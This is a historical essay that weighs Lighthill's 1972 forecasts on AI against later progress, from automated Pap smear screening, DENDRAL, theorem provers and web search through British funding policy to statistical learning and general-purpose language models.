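Lighthill was much too optimistic about one medical use of conventional image analysis, the automatic screening of cervical smears. He praised the British machines that measured grains and blood cells, and wrote that automatic analysis of smears "now seems achievable by these means". A smear test can reveal abnormal cells before they turn into cancer. Under the microscope, their nuclei look larger, darker and more irregular than normal, and it seems that a machine could measure these differences.

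Earlier attempts had already shown why this was hard. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014) describes an American machine, the Cytoanalyzer, that looked for large, dense nuclei. It also reacted to clumps of blood cells, mucus and overlapping normal cells, so it flagged every smear as suspicious. The project ended in the early 1960s, and a British machine that measured only the size of nuclei failed for the same reason later in the decade. A slide holds a few hundred thousand cells, so a machine that wrongly flags one normal cell in 10,000 produces 30 false alarms on a healthy woman's slide with 300,000 cells.

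Several prototypes of the 1980s were about as accurate as human screeners, but their microscopes and computers cost too much. The machines that reached the American market in the 1990s combined conventional image processing with neural networks:

- PAPNET first searched the slide at low resolution. An ordinary program and then a neural network ranked the suspicious objects, and a technician looked at pictures of the 64 worst.
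- AutoPap took detailed images of the most interesting areas and calculated up to 68 measurements. Classifiers used these to decide whether a person needed to look at the slide.

Bengtsson and Malm date the first regulatory approval to 1998, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both machines for narrower purposes in 1995. According to FDA records, it approved AutoPap as a quality-control device on 29 September. It approved PAPNET on 8 November, but only to help laboratories recheck smears they had already reported as negative (*Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System*, 1996). According to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, PAPNET never caught on, probably in part because it was expensive and found few extra cases.

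In May 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap, making it the first machine approved for initial screening of Pap smears. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that it gave fewer false negatives and false positives than existing practice in a trial with more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. But the approval limited its use. beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA's record, states that the machine could clear up to 25% of slides without human review and had to pick out at least 15% for a second reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides from high-risk patients.

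CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* mentions a federal rule that required laboratories to recheck 10% of eligible slides. A laboratory handling 100,000 such slides a year would therefore have needed 110,000 readings. With AutoPap, people would read 75,000 slides once and about 15,000 a second time, or 90,000 readings in all, assuming that these second readings replaced the old recheck. This was a useful reduction, but it came 26 years after Lighthill thought the whole job was within reach, and it needed learned classifiers as well as the conventional methods he had in mind.

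### Chemistry, stars and maps

DENDRAL, Lighthill's favourite example of domain knowledge, continued at Stanford into the early 1980s. An extension called Meta-DENDRAL derived new rules about how molecules break up from the spectra of known compounds, and its developers published some of these rules in a chemistry journal in 1976. Chemists also used the part of DENDRAL that lists every possible structure consistent with given constraints. Everyday laboratory work, however, came to rely on a simpler method that used conventional data processing. By the late 1990s the standard American library held mass spectra for more than 100,000 compounds, and a computer could compare an unknown spectrum with all of them in seconds. This method can't identify a compound that isn't in the library, and DENDRAL's reasoning would still have been useful in those cases, but most samples contain something that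 has already been measured.

The second Palomar sky survey photographed the whole northern sky, and its digitised plates contained roughly 50 million galaxies and two billion stars, mostly too faint to classify by eye. In the early 1990s Usama Fayyad of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and astronomers at Caltech built a program called SKICAT to classify them. The team took sharper telescope images of small parts of the same sky, in which astronomers could tell the faint objects apart. SKICAT then learned to predict the astronomers' classifications from measurements of the blurrier survey photographs.

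SKICAT distinguished stars from galaxies using decision trees, sequences of questions such as whether an object is wider than a certain value. The learning program chose the questions that best separated labelled stars and galaxies. SKICAT classified about 94% of test objects correctly, including many too faint for earlier surveys.

SKICAT used decision-tree learning, a general method that works just as well on loan applications. But astronomers chose what to measure, and some of the most useful measurements compared each object with definite stars on the same plate, which corrected for differences between photographs. SKICAT therefore supports Lighthill's prediction that progress would depend on the peculiarities of each kind of data. It also counts against his doubts about machine learning, because astronomers couldn't have written down the rules for objects they couldn't classify by eye.

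Lighthill chaired the steering committee of Britain's Experimental Cartography Unit, so he knew geographic data first-hand. He thought it needed quite specialised techniques, and he was right. An ordinary database index puts records in a single order, like names in a telephone book, but no single order keeps all neighbouring places together. In 1984 Antonin Guttman described the R-tree, which groups nearby objects into rectangles and those rectangles into larger ones. To find the pubs in one town, a program can skip every rectangle that doesn't overlap the town. This successful technique was conventional data processing, designed around a special property of geographic data. The Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, finished digitising its roughly 230,000 large-scale maps in 1995, and major database companies were selling spatial indexes by the end of the decade.

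### Theorem proving

In mathematics the most famous result of the period came from the kind of search that Lighthill thought would fail. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The first two state that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" make no difference. Writing + for "or" and *n* for "not", the third is

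*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

It is easy to check that ordinary true and false statements obey this law. The hard part is proving that anything obeying these three laws must obey all the others. Mathematicians, including the logician Alfred Tarski, had failed to settle the question for about 60 years.

William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved it in October 1996 after a search of about eight days. EQP combines existing equations to produce new ones, uses short equations to simplify long ones, discards any that exceed a length limit, and continues until it reaches its goal. It contains no information about how mathematicians think. The first two laws were built into EQP, which helped make the search manageable because the program treated all 1,680 ways of ordering and bracketing five different terms as the same expression.

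People still did part of the work. Steve Winker had already shown that the conjecture would follow from a weaker condition, which gave EQP an easier target, and McCune experimented with the length limits. But a general method succeeded, whereas Lighthill had expected progress to come from watching mathematicians at work.

Lighthill's expectation fits another line of research better. Robert Boyer and J Moore began building a prover in Edinburgh in the early 1970s by noticing which steps they took when proving theorems by hand, especially by induction. Lighthill lists Moore among the people he consulted. Their program's successor, ACL2, became useful to chip makers after Intel had to set aside $475 million in 1994 because its Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Testing can't rule out such errors, because two 64-bit numbers can form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, and trying them all at a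 billion a second would take around 10²² years. In 1995 Moore and two colleagues used ACL2 to prove that the division procedure of a competing chip, AMD's K5, was correct for every allowed input. They had to guide the program by supplying many intermediate results.

Chip designers also used model checking, which explores every state a circuit can reach and needs much less guidance. The number of states grows very rapidly with the size of the circuit, but by 1990 researchers had found a compact way to represent huge sets of states together, and they checked designs with more than 10²⁰ states. The method worked only for circuits with enough regularity, so engineers still had to break large chips into pieces.

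### Searching text

Lighthill found general retrieval systems "somewhat disappointing", especially for advanced research. Lam thought this was still true in 1990 of systems that tried to understand a question. He thought the real progress had come from brute-force keyword searches of whole texts, which faster computers had made possible.

Web search engines applied this method to almost any subject. When AltaVista opened in December 1995, it covered about 16 million pages. A search engine prepares an index that lists, for every word, the pages containing it, so a query for two words only requires comparing two lists. It then has to decide which pages to show first. One important idea dated from 1972, the year of Lighthill's report, when Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist married to Roger Needham, proposed giving rare words more weight. In a common version of her formula,

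weight of a word = log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

With base-10 logarithms, a word that appears in all 10 million pages gets a weight of 0, while one that appears in only 1,000 gets a weight of 4. In a search for "the heron", the formula puts nearly all the weight on "heron" without using the meaning of either word.

Anyone could fill a web page with popular search terms, so counting words alone was not enough to rank pages. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page described Google, which ranked pages by their links as well as their words. A page scored highly if many other pages linked to it, and a link counted for more if it came from a page with a high score and few other links. Brin and Page mentioned that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed its own page among the top ten results for its own name.

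By the late 1990s Lighthill's low opinion of general retrieval was out of date. Millions of people used search engines that contained no detailed knowledge of any subject. Google exploited a special characteristic of its data, the links between pages, as he had recommended for scientific databases, but pages on every subject have links, so the method remained general. Coverage was still poor. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated in 1999 that no search engine indexed more than about 16% of the web.

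## Whether the progress came from application fields or from general AI research

Lighthill's advice combined three claims, each of which could be true or false independently. He thought programs succeed to the degree that people build domain knowledge into them. He thought engineers who automate a particular job do not need a shared base of AI research. And he expected AI to split up, because each area would grow closer to its field of application than to the rest of AI. XCON, for example, ran on thousands of facts about one company's computers, as Lighthill would have expected, but its author wrote them in a language that came from general AI research.

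### The case for Lighthill

Lighthill thought events had proved him right. In 1986 the periodical Machine Intelligence News interviewed him, and the headline, recorded by Agar, quoted him as saying AI had developed "very much as I forecast". According to Michie's 1990 comments on Lam, Lighthill also said he had wanted to damp down enthusiasm for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. By 1986 companies were buying expert systems, most of which dealt with one narrow problem, so he had some grounds for satisfaction. But he was judging his own forecast, which still had eleven years to run.

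Lam, who had no part in the original dispute, reached a similar verdict in 1990. He thought Lighthill was wrong on some points but probably right on more. In his view, expert systems were perhaps the only part of AI with results ready to use, and the large ones had succeeded on particular problems. He thought much of the other progress wasn't AI at all. Programs that read print might owe nothing to AI, and Systran relied largely on conventional computing and ever larger dictionaries.

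This argument depends heavily on what counts as AI. Lam required some recognisable imitation of human thinking. He wrote in his rejoinder to critics that a dishwasher is very useful, but it doesn't wash up the way people do and nobody calls it AI. He even excluded alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program stop considering a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. McCarthy was one of several people who invented that method, and most AI researchers would count it among the field's early achievements. A definition that excludes every technique that works by calculation will always make AI look unproductive.

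Lam had better evidence from the market. He cited a July 1990 Wall Street Journal article on earlier forecasts that annual AI sales would reach $4 billion by that year. Actual sales were in the hundreds of millions. Spärck Jones, in *Re Lam*, thought critics were forgetting how few people worked on AI. Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, and she was surprised that such a small field had achieved as much as it had. Lam replied that molecular biology had attracted all those people by delivering results.

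### British funding and the self-fulfilling forecast

A forecast that influences funding can help make itself come true. In June 1972 the Science Research Council's own computing committee had marked machine intelligence for more support. Lighthill's survey superseded that plan, and in February 1973 the Council ended support for Freddy, Edinburgh's best-known robot. Freddy could pick the parts of a wooden toy out of a heap and put them together, so its loss of funding was an odd result of a survey that described factory assembly as especially promising. Michie, who had led the work, recalled that Lighthill asked to see the robot on his visit but didn't want a demonstration or an explanation from the project's leaders.

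Many researchers then left Britain, but in 1982 Lighthill wrote to the Council's chairman, John Kingman, that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Yet Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had just advised Kingman that Edinburgh needed to upgrade its staff and facilities significantly, as Agar found in Lighthill's papers. Needham had broadly supported Lighthill in 1973, so his advice is hard to dismiss as special pleading.

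Funding returned with the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who had led the inquiry behind it. The government was worried about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build new kinds of computers. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Creating an innovation ecosystem for AI* puts the programme's total cost at £350 million, shared with industry. The government's share was £200 million, of which it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects by July 1985, according to Hansard (1985). The programme covered AI, among other subjects, under the name "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) confirms that officials coined this name as a synonym for AI.

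The new name may have affected what researchers could study. Michie thought that it covered planning and logic programming but did not easily cover machine learning. He had a personal interest, since he worked on machine learning and had helped found a company that sold it. If Michie was right, Lighthill's influence made it harder to fund the methods that would do most to refute Lighthill. The programme's results were mixed. Its evaluators judged that it had largely met its technological aims, but Lam complained that one official review counted 150 to 200 extra academic staff as an achievement, when they had been hired to produce something.

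Lam considered the objection that Lighthill's forecast had fulfilled itself, and rejected it because so much AI research went on outside Britain. Michie replied that this was no comfort to the British researchers who had lost their jobs, which is true but doesn't address whether the forecast fulfilled itself. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American government support for computing, gives a better reason to doubt Lam. It reports that Lighthill's survey also raised questions in Washington. The Defense Department set up a panel on its own AI research, and DARPA, its research agency, moved money from robotics to work with a definite military purpose.

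Lighthill was only one influence on the Defense Department, which Congress had already told in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military use. The later shift toward applied work was still large. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share rose from 58% to 69%. Spending on basic research also nearly doubled, but because most of the money went to applied projects, they could be expected to produce many of the visible results.

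### What general research supplied

The programs that best support Lighthill's view of domain knowledge also show how much applied work borrowed from general AI research. DENDRAL, his favourite example, began in 1965 as a study of how a machine could reason scientifically, and its developers chose organic chemistry as the test case. One of them, Edward Feigenbaum, had trained under Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had written early programs meant to solve problems the way people do. By Lighthill's definitions, the motive behind DENDRAL belonged at least partly to Category B.

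MYCIN, DENDRAL's successor at Stanford, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Its developers kept the medical rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applies rules to a case, so others could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject. Companies sold inference engines without rules as "shells". The National Research Council cites an estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use by 1997. Each shell still needed domain knowledge before it could do anything, which supports Lighthill's view that such knowledge was essential, but the reuse of the same engine in different fields counts against his doubts about the need for shared research.

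XCON depended on general research for its speed as well as its language. Lam attributed its ability to handle so many rules partly to faster computers. Peter Jackson, in *Reply to Lam*, credited the Rete algorithm. Charles Forgy had developed Rete at Carnegie Mellon, and nothing in it is specific to computer parts. A simple rule program compares every condition of every rule with every fact at each step. With 10,000 rules of three conditions each and 500 facts, that makes 15 million comparisons per step, or 15 billion for an order that takes 1,000 steps. Rete stores which conditions the facts already satisfy and checks only the facts that have changed. If three facts change at each step, the total falls to 90 million. The true saving varies, because a real program must also check that the matching facts fit together.

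The programming language LISP had an even wider influence. McCarthy designed it for programs that reason with symbols, which constantly create and discard lists of unpredictable length, so LISP had to automatically reuse memory that a program no longer needed. Java, a general-purpose language that became very popular in the late 1990s, does the same, and the National Research Council traces the idea back to LISP. Lighthill had acknowledged benefits of this sort in 1972, but he added that ordinary computing laboratories had also produced excellent languages, and he expected them to keep supplying the theory that automation needed. He accepted that applied work needs a shared base but doubted that it had to come from AI.

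Speech recognition partly supports Lighthill on that point. James and Janet Baker went to Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s to work on DARPA's speech programme. Most of their rivals gave their programs rules of English and information about the speaker and the likely topic, which is roughly what Lighthill recommended. The Bakers relied on statistics about which words follow which, and soon got better results. They then moved to IBM, where their program took about an hour to decode a sentence. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which DARPA contracts helped support from 1986. Its first general dictation program, released in 1990, required users to pause between words. Its program for continuous speech came out in 1997, 22 years after the Bakers finished their doctorates. The hidden Markov models it used came from mathematics and statistics, but an AI programme had paid for much of the early work.

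The National Research Council's study relied on published accounts and on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had reason to think well of public funding. It also does not estimate what industry would have developed without that money. Its case is convincing for particular inventions whose history is easy to follow, such as MYCIN's inference engine, but much weaker for the claim that the whole investment paid off.

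McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, bet that the expert systems of 2010 would owe little to the applied projects of the 1980s and 1990s. He would probably have won, but the dominant methods by 2010 were mostly statistical, and he had hoped for better formal logic.

### Learning from data

Expert systems were hard to build because experts often can't explain what they know. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but takes several minutes to write the letters on a diagram of a blank keyboard, and makes mistakes. Michie used this example to argue that programs should learn from experts' recorded decisions. He wrote that the makers of one system for the German company Siemens could not feasibly have collected its more than 30,000 rules through interviews. The knowledge in such a system is still specific to one field, as Lighthill expected, but the method for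 extracting it is general.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) went much further. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, argued that general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls less than threefold during a three-year project, so the assumption looks sensible. Over Lighthill's 25 years, the price falls by a factor of about 5,800.

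Faster computers do not make blind search practical. With 10 choices at each step, 5,800 times the computing power lets a program look fewer than four steps further ahead, so Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion. Sutton's point applies to methods that gain more from extra computation, above all learning. Chess, one of Sutton's examples, is a less clear case. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but grandmasters had helped to tune how it evaluated them.

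The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that every solution so far had needed a great deal of human ingenuity, and that a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including that ingenuity. For example, people designed convolutional networks to slide the same detectors across the whole image, even though nobody specifies what a 7 looks like. Brooks also objected to specialised chips as an answer to the rising demand for computation, because engineers would have to design new ones for each new kind of problem.

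Brooks was right that people remained essential, but this is only weak support for Lighthill's claim, because a sliding detector is useful for cheques, faces and cells alike and so isn't domain knowledge in his sense. The finished products of the 1990s support his claim better. The Postal Service's address reader, for example, used general methods to recognise handwriting but also needed a list of every street. Learning reduced the amount of knowledge people had to write down themselves, and for speech it removed most of that work.

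### How AI split up, and what held it together

AI divided into separate research communities, much as Lighthill forecast. Robotics had its own international journal from 1982 and a large annual conference from 1984. Computer vision researchers held the first conference under the name Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in 1983, and started a second conference series and a dedicated journal in 1987. New international speech conferences started in 1989 and 1990. Researchers on document reading first held their own conference in 1991 and got a journal in 1998. By then a researcher could spend a career on one of these subjects and seldom attend a general AI meeting.

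But the new communities formed around kinds of problems and the mathematics for solving them, rather than fields of application. A vision conference brought together people who worked on factory parts, medical scans and satellite photographs. Their work was closer to the general research that Lighthill distrusted than to the specialised trades he had in mind. The general AI conferences also continued.

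Meanwhile, statistical methods were connecting these subjects again. Around 1990, members of IBM's speech group used their probability rule for speech recognition to translate French into English. The French sentence took the place of the sound, and possible English translations took the place of the spoken words. The program learned its probabilities from data that included more than a million pairs of sentences from the Canadian parliament's bilingual records. In American government tests in the early 1990s, it performed almost as well as Systran, which relied on rules and dictionaries written by hand over decades. Biologists also soon began using hidden Markov models to find genes and compare proteins.

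Statisticians and AI researchers also found that they had been inventing the same things. Both groups had developed decision trees by the mid-1980s, largely independently. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published an influential book on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts affect one another. That same year, two statisticians published an efficient way to calculate with them. Microsoft used such a network in research that led to the assistant in Office 97. The network estimated from users' actions what they were trying to do and whether they would welcome an offer of help.

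Lighthill had wanted AI researchers to work with control engineers, and in the 1990s some did, though they met over mathematics and not over factory equipment. Control theorists had long used an equation from the 1950s by the American mathematician Richard Bellman. In a simple case it reads

value of a state = the largest possible (immediate reward + value of the next state)

If one adjustment to a machine earns £5 now and leads to a state worth £20, and another earns £8 but leads to a state worth £15, the first is better because its total is £25 rather than £23. Engineers normally needed a model of the machine to work out these values. In 1989 Christopher Watkins, a doctoral student at Cambridge, showed how a program could learn them by trying actions and observing the results. In 1996 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, two control theorists at MIT, published a book that gave such learning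 methods a firmer mathematical basis. This link between AI and control theory was much narrower than the one between AI and statistics, and most industrial controllers of the time did not use these methods.

### General-purpose models after 2000

In 1972 Lighthill reported the view that highly general learning systems would not arrive before the end of the century, which was correct. He made no forecast beyond 2000, but the reason he gave, the combinatorial explosion, was not limited to that period, so his reasoning can still be tested against later events.

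Large language models got around it. These neural networks learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing by gradually adjusting billions of weights. Training shapes the weights so that relevant facts tend to come up together, without the model ever listing all the possible combinations of the facts it has learned. The model still depends on human knowledge, far more of it than DENDRAL ever had, but nobody needs to select and encode it for each field. By 2025 a single general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could read a photographed document, transcribe a recording and translate the result.

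The most striking example comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Lighthill had expected progress to come from close observation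 of how mathematicians prove theorems. Claude had learned from a vast amount of written mathematics, a kind of observation that Lighthill could not have had in mind.

Specialised systems can still do better than general models on a single task. In October 2025 the Chinese company Baidu released PaddleOCR-VL, a small document-reading model that scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a standard test. The same autumn, Tencent reported that its translation model had ranked first on automatic scores in 30 of the 31 language pairs in an international competition. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen led a public ranking of English speech recognisers that year, with a word error rate of about 5.6%. Stronger general models have come out since, so some of these systems may no longer be ahead. All three contain or grew out of general language models. Canary-Qwen, for instance, joins a sound-processing component to a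 model that Alibaba had trained on ordinary text.
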